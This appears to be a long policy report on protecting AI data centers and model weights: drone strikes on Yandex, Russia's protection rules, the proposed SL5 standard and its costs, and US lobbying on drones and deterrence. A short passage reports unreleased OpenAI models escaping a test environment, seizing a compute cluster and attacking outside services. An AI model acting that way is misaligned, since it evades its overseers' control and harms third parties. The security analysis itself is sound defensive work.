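On October 10, after the second strike, Yandex added drones, missiles and other weapons to the force majeure clause in its user agreement to limit what it might owe. The online retailers Wildberries and Ozon had made the same change in July, according to ComNews' *Хоть под землю провались* (2026). Yandex may still face claims over the first two strikes because they came before the change, although a court might excuse it anyway. The new clause leaves customers with more of the losses from later attacks, which slightly weakens Yandex's incentive to pay for protection.

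Yandex can't pass on all its losses this way. At the end of October it withdrew its forecast of revenue for the year.

### Who was supposed to protect the sites?

Before Ukraine attacked Yandex, the Russian state had begun to press data center owners to protect their facilities. In late August President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure if its operator fails to protect it adequately, including from drones. The decree covers telecommunications among other sectors, and Russian media reported that it was also affecting data centers, especially those that serve government agencies and banks. By September some operators had begun to better protect their outdoor equipment.

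The authorities and the military had also discussed defenses with businesses before the strikes, but the arrangements for Yandex's sites aren't public. Meduza noticed small-arms fire at the drones in videos of the attacks and concluded that the sites probably had mobile fire teams or automatic turrets. These can bring down a few slow drones but can't stop a large attack.

Yandex had no good substitute for national air defenses, which were concentrated around Moscow. Meduza argues that Moscow is the only place where Russia can provide layered air defense. None of the three sites that Ukraine hit was in the Moscow region, while two of the three it did not hit were. Six sites are too few to prove that air defenses protected the ones near Moscow, and Ukrainian drones have reached the city before. But an operator choosing a site in Russia now has a reason to build near Moscow, where the state's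 protection is strongest, even though the city is also a major target.

After the strikes, Russian pro-war Telegram channels accused Yandex of inaction and even sabotage, pointing out that critical infrastructure was unprotected. Meduza rejects the accusation and blames Russia's shortage of air defenses, a much more plausible explanation. Yandex had nothing to gain from the destruction of its own data centers, and the state, short of interceptors, had left the company to defend itself with rifles and perhaps turrets.

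The accusation could still hurt Yandex, because the August decree would give officials legal grounds to take over its sites if they decided it had neglected its defenses. An owner in this position has to fear its own government as well as the enemy. That gives it a strong reason to spend on protection, but some of the money may go to measures that look good in an inspection and do little against a drone. The oil company Rosneft acknowledged in a leaked document that many of the defenses Russia uses, including nets and metal barriers, could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

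Yandex also tried to make its data centers harder to find by blurring them on the satellite images in its maps service and taking down its web page about the supercomputers. Ukraine already knew where the data centers were, and the Internet Archive still has a copy of the page.

### The government's advice and the bill

Maksut Shadayev, Russia's minister for digital development, called the attacks "unprecedented" and said his ministry was working with the Defense Ministry to protect the company's other sites. Yandex would get military help but might lose some control. In BFM's *«У Минобороны специфические подходы, владельцам ЦОД может не понравиться»* (2026), an expert warned that the Defense Ministry has its own way of doing things and that data center owners might not like it.

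By October 25 the digital ministry had approved recommendations for protecting all Russian data centers from drones, including those planned or under construction. The ministry has not published the full document, but Kommersant has examined it. Its article *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА* (2026) describes three categories. K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could interrupt key functions of the state for an hour or more. K2 covers sites that support important regional or industrial systems, where a disruption could last at least four hours. K3 covers corporate data centers whose loss would badly hurt particular organizations without serious consequences for the country.

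The ministry prefers to put K1 sites underground or in bunkers but accepts ordinary above-ground buildings for the other two categories, according to Vesti's *Дата-центры в России разделят на три категории по уровню угроз* (2026). It also recommends nets, electronic jamming, camouflage and backups for essential services. Buildings should protect the server halls, cooling and power supply from blasts and fragments. Operators would share a situation center and work with the Defense Ministry, the emergency services and the National Guard, as Govorit Moskva reported in *В Минцифры согласовали рекомендации по защите центров обработки данных от БПЛА* (2026).

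An AI developer would not rank high on this scale. A data center that only trained models would probably fall into K3, because the government could keep working without it. It would move up if it also hosted tax records or a payment system. A company that wants the best state protection therefore has a reason to take on government work, although this could make its buildings more attractive targets. The ministry's early choices also suggest that AI developers would not be a top priority. On October 21 a deputy minister said that a task force had already picked out communications sites for protection, and stressed the need for backup nodes and trunk lines.

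Data centers can have thick walls without unusual construction. ComNews gives the example of beCloud, a Belarusian company that opened a data center in 2016 with outer walls of aerated concrete 40 centimeters thick and a roof on a reinforced concrete base at least as thick. The article's comparison to a bunker is fair for the roof, but aerated concrete is full of air bubbles and much weaker than reinforced concrete. Cooling and power equipment outside the walls would also be exposed.

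Market participants told Kommersant that the recommended measures would work and raise providers' prices by about 10 percent, on top of inflation. This figure has been widely repeated, but it is rough. Its unnamed sources gave no time frame, and companies that sell computing have an interest in preparing their customers for higher prices. The estimate probably assumes modest changes to existing buildings, since new underground halls would cost far more.

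A further 10 percent increase would be painful for Yandex's customers, but no more so than the yearly increases they were already used to. Yandex raised the price of most cloud services by 8 percent in 2025 and of many by another 5 to 10 percent in 2026, mainly because equipment had become more expensive.

A 10 percent increase in the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays SpaceX each month would come to $125 million a month. However, the Russian figure may not apply to AI data centers. Chips make up much more of their cost than of an ordinary data center's, so the same concrete and nets would add a smaller percentage.

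Customers would pay most of this through higher prices if the operators can pass on their costs, but the operators have to find the money first. Kommersant reports that the state is helping by subsidizing loans, spreading data centers across the regions and working out defenses with the military. A subsidized loan makes it easier to build walls, but the owner still has to repay it if drones destroy the building. The company therefore has more reason to protect its sites than it would if the state promised to cover its losses.

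### Few safer places to build

A company that can't defend its data centers at home might move them abroad. Russian law makes this difficult by prohibiting companies from storing Russian citizens' data in other countries. The rule was part of a plan for a "sovereign internet" that foreign governments couldn't switch off, but it has also kept the data within reach of Ukrainian drones.

Yandex has had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, and the law might let it train some models there, as long as the training data contained no personal information about Russians. But some of its most useful data, such as search histories and conversations with its assistant, Alice, would have to stay in Russia. Yandex would also need chips, and American export controls are meant to stop Russian companies from getting the best ones in any country.

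Companies can legally move data centers east within Russia. Russian media reported as early as 2023 that some were considering sites beyond the Ural Mountains, partly because of drone attacks on Moscow. Most didn't move, and a source told Kommersant that 80 to 90 percent of the country's commercial data center capacity is still in European Russia, mainly around Moscow and St. Petersburg, where most of the customers are. Training doesn't need to be close to customers, so Yandex could put its supercomputers in Siberia and keep only its everyday services in the west, but it hasn't said where the new sites are.

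Yandex should have known before the strikes that its data centers could be hit, since Ukraine had been sending drones against airports, refineries and factories deep inside Russia for years. Because Yandex owned the data centers, it stood to lose both the buildings and the work inside them, which gave it a stronger incentive to protect them than an American lab or its landlord has. It still planned for the loss of only one site at a time, even though Iran had knocked out several of Amazon's data centers earlier that year. Ownership evidently wasn't enough to make the company prepare for a larger loss.

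Yandex's plans from before the attacks suggest the same. It had intended to open an 80-megawatt data center in the Vladimir region by 2027, with four times the capacity of the site that Ukraine shut down there.

### Yandex since the attacks

On November 26 Yandex put the companies that own its data centers under the management of a single subsidiary, IT-Infra. Nikolai Ivanov, who had run those companies and had worked at Yandex for 17 years, lost his post as director. CNews first reported the change in *Смещен с постов топ-менеджер, построивший дата-центры «Яндекса»* (2026), under a headline that presents it as a dismissal. Yandex called the reorganization a technical change that would make its scattered infrastructure easier to manage, and said Ivanov would get "other functions" and continue to lead data center projects. The timing suggests a connection with the strikes, but Yandex probably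 wouldn't keep Ivanov in charge of such projects if it blamed him for the damage.

So far, Yandex has moved its supercomputers, changed its contracts, reorganized its management and accepted the military's help. It has also said it will keep using the supercomputers to train foundation models, the large general models on which it builds its AI products.

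## The SL5 standard and the cost of resisting state attackers

Ukraine stopped Yandex's supercomputers with drones. A state that is not at war with a lab's home country would more likely use hackers and insiders, who can steal a model or sabotage one during training without an open attack. Security Level 5 (SL5) is a proposed standard for keeping such attackers out. Thicker walls and interceptors leave the work inside a data center largely unchanged, but SL5 would change how a lab's researchers work every day, so it would slow the lab down as well as cost it money.

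### Five levels of security

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organization RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, nearly half of them staff at frontier labs, and ranked security by the strongest attackers it would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
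| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The same agency could carry out an SL4 attack one year and an SL5 attack the next, depending on how badly it wanted to succeed. A lab that faces no new attackers can therefore still come to need SL5 if it builds something that a foreign government cares about more than almost anything else.

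The upper levels are much harder to reach. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Some experts thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case a lab could pay for SL5 and still have its model stolen.

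### What the 2026 standard requires

RAND offered its lists of measures as a guide. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with labs, data center operators and former officials. In the draft, they thank security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that this does not imply their endorsement. They also thank executives of security companies, which could gain business from a strict standard.

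Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack by roughly 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of anything public. They want to protect the weights of a lab's most capable models and the research and software behind them. They also want to protect the models' input data, which an attacker could poison, and their outputs, which an attacker could use to train a copy. RAND's 2024 study covered only weight theft, whereas the SL5 standard also covers tampering and disruption, the kinds of sabotage that the MAIM thesis predicts.

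Under the draft, a lab first disconnects its most sensitive work from the internet. Within this network, the weights sit in smaller "enclaves" that run only tested and approved code. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave. For example, the weights of a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes. If the connection out of the enclave were limited to 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy them. The same connection could still carry about 16,000 words of text per second, which is plenty for a research team.

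The AI chips themselves should encrypt the data they send to one another, resist physical tampering, and protect a model even if hackers control the computer around them. Current chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, don't do all of this. Chipmakers take years to add such features, so a lab has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

Employees would fall into five tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. Only people in the top tier could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and they would have to enter in pairs. The background checks imitate government clearances but rely on sources a private company can lawfully consult. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this will be enough against the attackers they have in mind.

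Labs would also have to inspect hardware for counterfeits and tampering, and quarantine all outside data until they had screened it for content designed to corrupt a model. Nobody can yet reliably detect such content when a skilled attacker has hidden it. The draft's building requirements come from the American government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, which call for soundproof walls, shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking double doors and, as far as safety codes permit, no windows.

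### When AI does the research

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its own AI research. They argue that by then a frontier model will be worth more for the research it does inside the lab than for the revenue it earns from customers, and rival states will have strong reasons to steal it or stop it. Fully automating AI research is also the clearest red line in the MAIM thesis.

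In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that a lab sabotaged just as automated research takes off might never catch up. Nobody knows whether it would have months or only days to recover.

Forecasts differ on when this will happen. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, noted that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated full automation by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research organization METR, AI does more than 99 percent of the tasks by 2032.

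Automating AI research would make SL5 more valuable to a lab and less disruptive. Today a lab depends on serving customers and on researchers sharing ideas freely, and SL5 interferes with both. Once AI does most of the research, rules on where people can work and whom they can talk to should slow the research less. A lab therefore has good reason to put off the most disruptive measures until then.

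A lab can't put off the construction, so Thiergart and colleagues want labs to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting programs early enough to have SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. They also want labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) argues similarly for building the tools now, since having them doesn't slow a lab down until it uses them.

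Six months is still a long time in this race. A lab would have to accept the restrictions while it still relied on people and customers, and before it knew whether automated research would work. A lab with a competitor close behind would be tempted to wait a little longer.

### What it would cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much SL5 would cost a lab or delay its research. The draft standard gives no figure for either, and RAND describes the productivity losses without measuring them.

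Nevo gives the closest available estimate of the price, which is that full-scale SL5 data centers owned by the government would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. But large AI data centers already cost that much. Stargate UAE will cost about $30 billion without any known plan to meet SL5, so it is hard to tell from Nevo's estimate how much the security would add. If the security added $20 billion, that would be less than 4 percent of what Anthropic has committed to its main computing suppliers. A leading lab could probably afford that, but would have more trouble making up the time it lost meeting the standard.

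Researchers would lose some of that time to the rules on code. Inside an enclave, they couldn't write a few lines and run them right away, because every program would first need testing and a digital signature. The draft allows freer experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, which should help a good deal.

Keeping research ideas secret could slow a lab more than protecting its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a newer RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. An algorithmic idea can be short enough to explain over dinner, so a lab can't contain it by limiting data transfers and has to restrict its people instead.

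At the fourth of the five security levels, employees would have to report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, submit publications for review and give up AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At the fifth, nobody could work on protected ideas remotely, and some staff might live on site. The most sensitive teams also could not share members, which would be especially awkward in AI because researchers often combine ideas from different areas.

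The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that these measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it. The study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research, compared with eight in security engineering or leadership, so it is better evidence of what spies can do than of how much the defenses would slow a lab.

SL5 would also make hiring harder. Thiergart pointed out in the 2025 talk that labs rely on many engineers who aren't American citizens and can't easily be replaced. Government clearances take too long for the industry, and few engineers want to move to a data center in the desert. A competitor with looser rules could hire the engineers who refused these conditions.

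SL5's isolated network has no connection to the public, so a lab could not sell access to its best model from inside it. A connection fast enough to serve customers would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal the model. If a million people were each receiving ten words a second, their answers would need about 60 megabytes per second, enough to copy out a two-terabyte model in a little over nine hours. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a lab could serve customers at SL5 at all.

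A lab might get around this by selling an older model under weaker security and keeping the newest for its own research. But choosing to compete using weaker models seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth, and the lab would give up revenue it needs to pay for computing.

### The penalty for acting alone

Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. They suffer only part of the harm when someone compromises their systems, and a company that invests heavily in security when its competitors don't falls behind them.

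If SL5 slowed a lab's research by 20 percent, the lab would do 9.6 months' worth of work in a year while its competitors did 12. A six-month lead would disappear in two and a half years, even if no foreign government attacked the lab.

Anthropic has acted on this concern. It promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in a new version released in February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. It recast SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry and kept the protections it already had.

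Anthropic takes theft by states seriously, yet it would not commit on its own even to the level below SL5. This is the clearest evidence that competition limits what a lab will promise on security. Competition may not be the only reason Anthropic held back, since a company has little to gain from promising protection it isn't sure it can deliver.

Other safety work is under similar pressure. Some outside testers told Axios that labs now give them days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Companies that won't wait a few weeks for testing are unlikely to voluntarily accept years of slower research.

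A common rule would remove much of the penalty. If every American lab had to accept the same 20 percent slowdown, none would lose ground to the others. Foreign labs could still catch up but would find it harder to do so by stealing. As with any joint slowdown, the labs might need enforcement to prevent cheating.

Public money can pay for special buildings and research on safer chips, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a researcher who needs approval to run a program. Subsidies are therefore most useful for getting SL5 ready, while common rules are most useful for getting labs to use it. IFP proposes that American agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. It also wants any new policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies.

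### Does security pay for itself?

A lab might want SL5 even if its competitors don't adopt it, because a lead is worth little if someone steals it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked ideas could wipe out an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build.

Whether SL5 is worth the slowdown depends on how far ahead the lab is. If SL5 slows a lab by 20 percent, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress a year. For a lab with a six-month lead, SL5 breaks even if it prevents an attack that would otherwise have a 40 percent chance each year of erasing that lead. With a one-year lead, a 20 percent chance is enough. A lab only one month ahead should not adopt SL5, because it would lose more time to the slowdown than to a certain theft. These figures count only lost time, but they suggest that labs have the least reason to protect themselves in a close race, when states have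 the most labs worth stealing from.

A foreign government that stole a model would probably give it to its own companies. If China stole a model from Anthropic, Anthropic might lose some sales to Chinese developers, but it would be just as far ahead of OpenAI and Google as before. It could lose that lead by spending heavily to prevent the theft. Sabotage, however, sets a lab back against both domestic and foreign competitors. The business case for security is therefore stronger for sabotage than for theft, even though labs and RAND have focused more on theft.

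Labs also have reason to want isolated networks because their own models sometimes escape. According to IFP, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Thiergart and colleagues note that defenses against states overlap substantially with defenses against a model that tries to escape or sabotage research, though their draft has no measures specific to such models. A lab that fears such an escape may find part of SL5 worth buying even if it thinks a foreign attack is unlikely.

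A lab can also get a good deal of protection from less demanding security measures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think their first two levels impose little burden, and that companies in defense and other sensitive industries already achieve something like the third. Stopping at the third level leaves a lab exposed to the states it worries about most, but avoids the measures that would slow it down.

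### Where the labs stand

Most labs seem to be around the middle of the scale. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that they were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The estimate was an informal judgment from working with the labs, which have had a year and a half to improve since.

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover a state that develops a new method of attack specifically for Anthropic. The company expected to need protection from state-level theft later, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still lists its recommendations for the industry separately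 from its own safety roadmap.

Other labs had promised less when Nevo compared them in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any particular level. Published promises don't show exactly how secure a company is, since it may do more than it promises and has good reason not to describe its defenses in detail.

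The task force is also building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with the labs and hopes to have a workable design by 2028, according to a team member's profile on the website of MATS, a research training program. Joint preparation fits the labs' incentives well because it takes few resources, slows none of them down, and does not require any of them to be the first to work under the restrictions.

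### Attacks that SL5 would not stop

Thiergart and colleagues list insiders, tampered supplies, break-ins, hacking, leaked signals and malicious data as the ways an attacker might get in. They don't mention missiles or drones, and a room built to contain radio signals offers no particular protection from a bomb. RAND's 2024 study includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, but only as ways to steal a model.

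The draft also leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression that different protected areas share. Those systems were weak points in the strikes on Amazon and Yandex, and a hacker could attack them too.

SL5 may make a lab more vulnerable to missile attack. A lab can reduce that risk by spreading its training over several sites, but the draft standard forbids network links between enclaves, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. If the sites exchanged results once a day and each training step took ten seconds, they would run 8,640 steps between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training this way may be infeasible, and they are asking for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. If not, a lab would have to choose between keeping its training in one building to guard against infiltration and spreading it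 out to guard against missiles.

Keeping spies out could also make an open attack more likely, which is partly why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose superpower-proof security. The lab would then have to rely on its government to deter an attack or shoot down incoming weapons.

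## What American AI companies ask the government to protect

Labs and cloud providers can't shoot down missiles or punish a foreign state, so they depend on governments to do both. Yet their biggest joint appeal to governments concerns hackers, and their newest lobbying group began by fighting U.S. states that want to block data centers. The more detailed plans for protecting AI infrastructure from foreign states come from researchers and advocacy groups.

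### Help against hackers

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and AWS, along with banks and security firms (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). The number of signatories later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*.

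The signatories expect AI to make cyberattacks much more common and sophisticated within months. They ask governments to share threat intelligence, coordinate the response to attacks across borders, and fund cyber defense for essential services that can't afford it. They also want governments to give more defenders access to capable AI and to "impose costs on attackers".

Most of this help would go to hospitals, water utilities and local governments. The letter treats AI companies as suppliers of defense that should offer others models, training and "significant funding". The companies would also gain customers if governments paid hospitals to use defensive AI. Only the requests for shared intelligence and for punishing attackers would do much to protect a lab from a foreign state.

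The letter doesn't mention drones, air defense, insurance or secure sites, although AWS signed it almost six months after Iran first struck AWS data centers. The omission is only weak evidence that companies don't want such help, because the letter is about cybersecurity. A company might also prefer to ask for air defense in private, because a public request would show an enemy which sites lack it.

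In other documents, labs have asked for more on their own behalf. In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to set up classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, speed up security clearances for people in the industry, and develop new security standards for AI facilities. OpenAI published a five-point cyber defense plan in 2026. VPNCentral's *OpenAI releases five-point plan to strengthen AI-powered cyber defense* predicts that the plan will speed up the exchange of threat intelligence between governments, labs and security companies.

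Sharing intelligence is probably the easiest of these requests to grant. An agency that has already discovered a foreign operation can warn a lab with little extra work, though it risks exposing its source. Under a June 2026 executive order, the government took a step in this direction by creating Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share information about AI-related cyber threats. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *AI* (2026), Gold Eagle's terms were still unsettled in August, which gave companies a chance to shape them.

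Companies have been more careful about asking for public money to cover their own losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could make data centers cheaper to finance. After an outcry, Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. The dispute was about loans rather than war damage, but it suggests that a request for public insurance would also be unpopular.

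### Lobbying for permission to build

OpenAI, SoftBank and the investment company Blackstone formed the American Infrastructure Alliance in the fall of 2026. Its first job was to stop US states from blocking AI data centers, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). Six months before the alliance formed, Iran had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, in which OpenAI and SoftBank are also partners.

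Cama (2026) found in *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* that the number of companies and groups that reported lobbying on data centers doubled in a year. The count includes more than AI companies, and it doesn't separate lobbying on security from lobbying on power, taxes or permits.

Companies have good commercial reasons to put permits first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year's delay to a campus would cost a lab $5 billion and an attack on the campus would cost $15 billion. If a state legislature has a 20 percent chance of causing the delay, the expected loss is $1 billion. If a site in the American interior has a 0.1 percent chance of being attacked that year, the expected loss is only $15 million. An attack would have to be more than 60 times as likely for the expected losses to be equal, and in the Gulf it might be.

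### The fight over "critical infrastructure"

In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the federal government to declare key AI models, companies and supporting industries critical infrastructure. It wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to take the lead, CyberScoop reported. The proposal would bring AI companies closer to the agencies that protect dams and nuclear plants.

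CISA has proposed four tests for a critical infrastructure sector, which Americans for Responsible Innovation applies to AI. The sector's assets must serve a common function, and losing them must gravely harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. Existing rules must also leave gaps, and better coordination must help fill them. Whether existing rules leave gaps may be the hardest test to settle, because information technology is already one of the 16 official sectors, so the government could extend the existing arrangements to AI instead of creating a seventeenth.

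The benefits of critical infrastructure status vary by country. In Ukraine, it gives cloud facilities priority for air and cyber defense, guaranteed energy and access to international reconstruction money, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). In the United States, it would mainly bring coordination and information sharing, not air defense. It could also bring new duties. Justice, in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, presents designation as an alternative to relying solely on voluntary measures by companies.

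Critics fear that AI companies would use the designation against their opponents at home. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have spent months seeking this designation, which would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about American citizens. Boguslaw's sources expect officials to use it mainly to watch critics of AI. This is a prediction, and Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group, not a trade association. But the companies do face a large protest movement, and a channel built to share warnings about foreign spies could also be used to share reports about local activists.

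### Who may stop a drone

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so the owner of a data center commits a crime by shooting one down, even over its own land. Jamming the drone's radio link is also illegal. Guards can call the police, but until recently only a few federal departments could legally bring a drone down.

The SAFER SKIES Act extended that power to trained state and local police, who can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, welcome this on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, but complain that too few officers qualify. By July 2026, only 46 of the roughly 18,000 U.S. police agencies had staff with the required training. A single FBI school in Alabama certifies all the officers, and the Chamber wants the government to open more schools.

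Even a trained police department may be too far away. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers the last five kilometers in three minutes, so the officers and their equipment would have to be at the data center already to be of much use.

Owners may not even be sure how they can lawfully look for drones. The government's interim rule lists cameras, radar and acoustic sensors as needing no special authority, but it omits radio sensors, which are among the best tools for finding a drone and its path. Crenshaw and Roberti want the government to confirm that wiretapping laws don't prohibit owners from collecting a drone's position and speed.

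The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed letting owners of critical infrastructure apply directly for no-fly zones for drones. The law firm Venable (2026) explains that a private company currently needs a government sponsor to get one. The FAA's *Designation—Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft* (2026) would require owners to show that their site meets the criteria for its sector and that drones endanger it. Owners would gain no power to detect or stop drones. A no-fly zone mainly keeps law-abiding pilots away, so guards and police can be more suspicious of any drone that remains.

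Private sites endorsed by the Pentagon or a federal security or intelligence agency could get stricter zones. Flying into some of these zones could be a crime under national defense rules. A lab or cloud provider that works for those agencies would presumably get an endorsement more easily, which is another reason to build closer ties with the government.

Not all technology companies want the tightest drone rules. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026) support protecting critical sites, but the trade group's members also want to deliver parcels by drone. It asks for automated notices instead of a manual form for each flight through a restricted zone. It also wants the federal rule to override state laws that keep drones away from critical facilities. One such law, in Nevada, bans drones within 500 feet horizontally or 250 feet vertically of a critical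 facility without the owner's consent. If the FAA agreed, some sites could have less legal protection than they do now.

The ACLU (2026) and three other civil liberties groups accept that drones seriously threaten some facilities, but warn that flight restrictions can interfere with newsgathering. A no-fly zone over a data center would barely hinder a saboteur, but a journalist who wanted to film the center's gas turbines would probably obey it.

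In November 2026 the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone equipment. The FAA will quickly assess whether each system endangers other aircraft, since jamming can disrupt their navigation and communications (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The agencies haven't published the agreement. An FAA official said it sets out each agency's role and will eventually lead to a list of approved technologies (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

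An agreement between agencies can't change criminal law, so it gives private owners no new powers. It may help them indirectly if police get approved equipment sooner. Broader powers would have to come from Congress. The Department of Homeland Security asked Congress for broader powers in June, according to IANS's *US seeks new powers to stop drone threats* (2026).

All of this concerns small drones, while the military is responsible for defending against missiles and long-range drones. A state can still use small drones far from any front, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it smuggled some into Russia in trucks and launched them close to air bases. It is less clear whether American data centers need protection from such an attack. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, warned police and officials not to confuse "a sense of vulnerability with a sense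 of threat". American data centers are vulnerable, but the strikes of 2026 hit countries that were already at war or within easy reach of a country that was.

### A promise to retaliate

Deterrence could protect many sites at once. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes a national strategy with a secret part and a public one. The secret part would be a detailed guide for officials on how to respond to different kinds of theft or sabotage. The public part would be short and deliberately less specific.

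Officials need a plan before a crisis, or they may respond too slowly or too harshly. To be deterred, a foreign government must believe that an attack will have consequences, but if it knows exactly which attacks would trigger a response, it can safely do anything just short of them. A precise public threat would also force the president to either carry it out or lose credibility.

Private ownership of AI labs makes a US threat to retaliate for attacks on them less credible. The United States has no clear commitment to defend labs' models or data centers, so a rival may reasonably expect to get away with an attack. The government can usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, but proving it in public is harder. A deterrence strategy would therefore have to specify when to retaliate without public proof and what companies owe in return for protection.

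Naming AI as a strategic asset could also encourage the attacks it is meant to prevent, because rivals learn what is valuable and perhaps what is poorly defended.

Experts who assessed the agenda's priorities considered the idea important but difficult. It ranks first for importance in the summary, although the heading of its own section puts it tenth, apparently by mistake. It isn't among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also accounts for effort and how much others are already doing. Fourteen workshop participants scored the options and seven other people judged how hard each would be, so small differences in rank mean little. Sharing information and incident reports ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, so it is the more practical place to start. No government office is currently responsible for extending deterrence to AI.

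*The Cyber Gap* (Ferren, Segal and Doshi, Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026) argues that the United States has neither the defenses nor the credible threats to counter China's hackers. It recommends building a shared understanding of Chinese hacking campaigns, imposing consequences on China for them, strengthening networks and rebuilding the federal government's capacity. The first two recommendations closely match what the AI companies asked for in August.

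AWS's customers may want assurances that nobody will bomb its Gulf sites again, but the Council on Foreign Relations points out in its analysis of the Yandex strikes that AWS, Microsoft, Oracle and Google can't reasonably give them on their own. American deterrence might not provide them either, since Iran was already under American attack when it struck the sites.

### Building on government land

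A company could also put its data center on land that the government already guards. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force offered private developers about 3,100 acres on five bases.

The Energy Department emphasized that its land had power infrastructure in place and could get faster permits for new power plants. President Biden had issued an order tying the use of federal land to security requirements for developers, but President Trump revoked it in July 2025. The companies' interest in this land is therefore better evidence that they need electricity than that they fear attack.

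A site inside a military base would still have some advantages, such as controlled roads and armed guards nearby. Protection from drones might also be easier to get, though a private tenant doesn't automatically share the base's defenses. But in a war, the site would be even more exposed to attacks on the base than Stargate UAE, which is only near a military base.

Federal land gives the government a simple way to recover its costs. As landlord, it could require certain defenses in the lease and include the cost of extra guards in the rent.

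### Who should pay?

Few of these proposals come with a detailed budget, but most of the costs would fall in predictable places:

| Measure | Who would mainly pay |
|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | Taxpayers for gathering it, companies for acting on it |
| Cyber defense for essential services | Taxpayers, with some help from AI companies |
| Deterrence strategy | Taxpayers, and the whole country if retaliation leads to a wider conflict |
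| Police trained to stop drones | Federal and local taxpayers |
| Drone no-fly zones | Site owners, the FAA and drone operators |
| Security standards for data centers | Owners at first, then the labs that rent from them |
| Rent that covers protection on federal land | Developers and their tenants |

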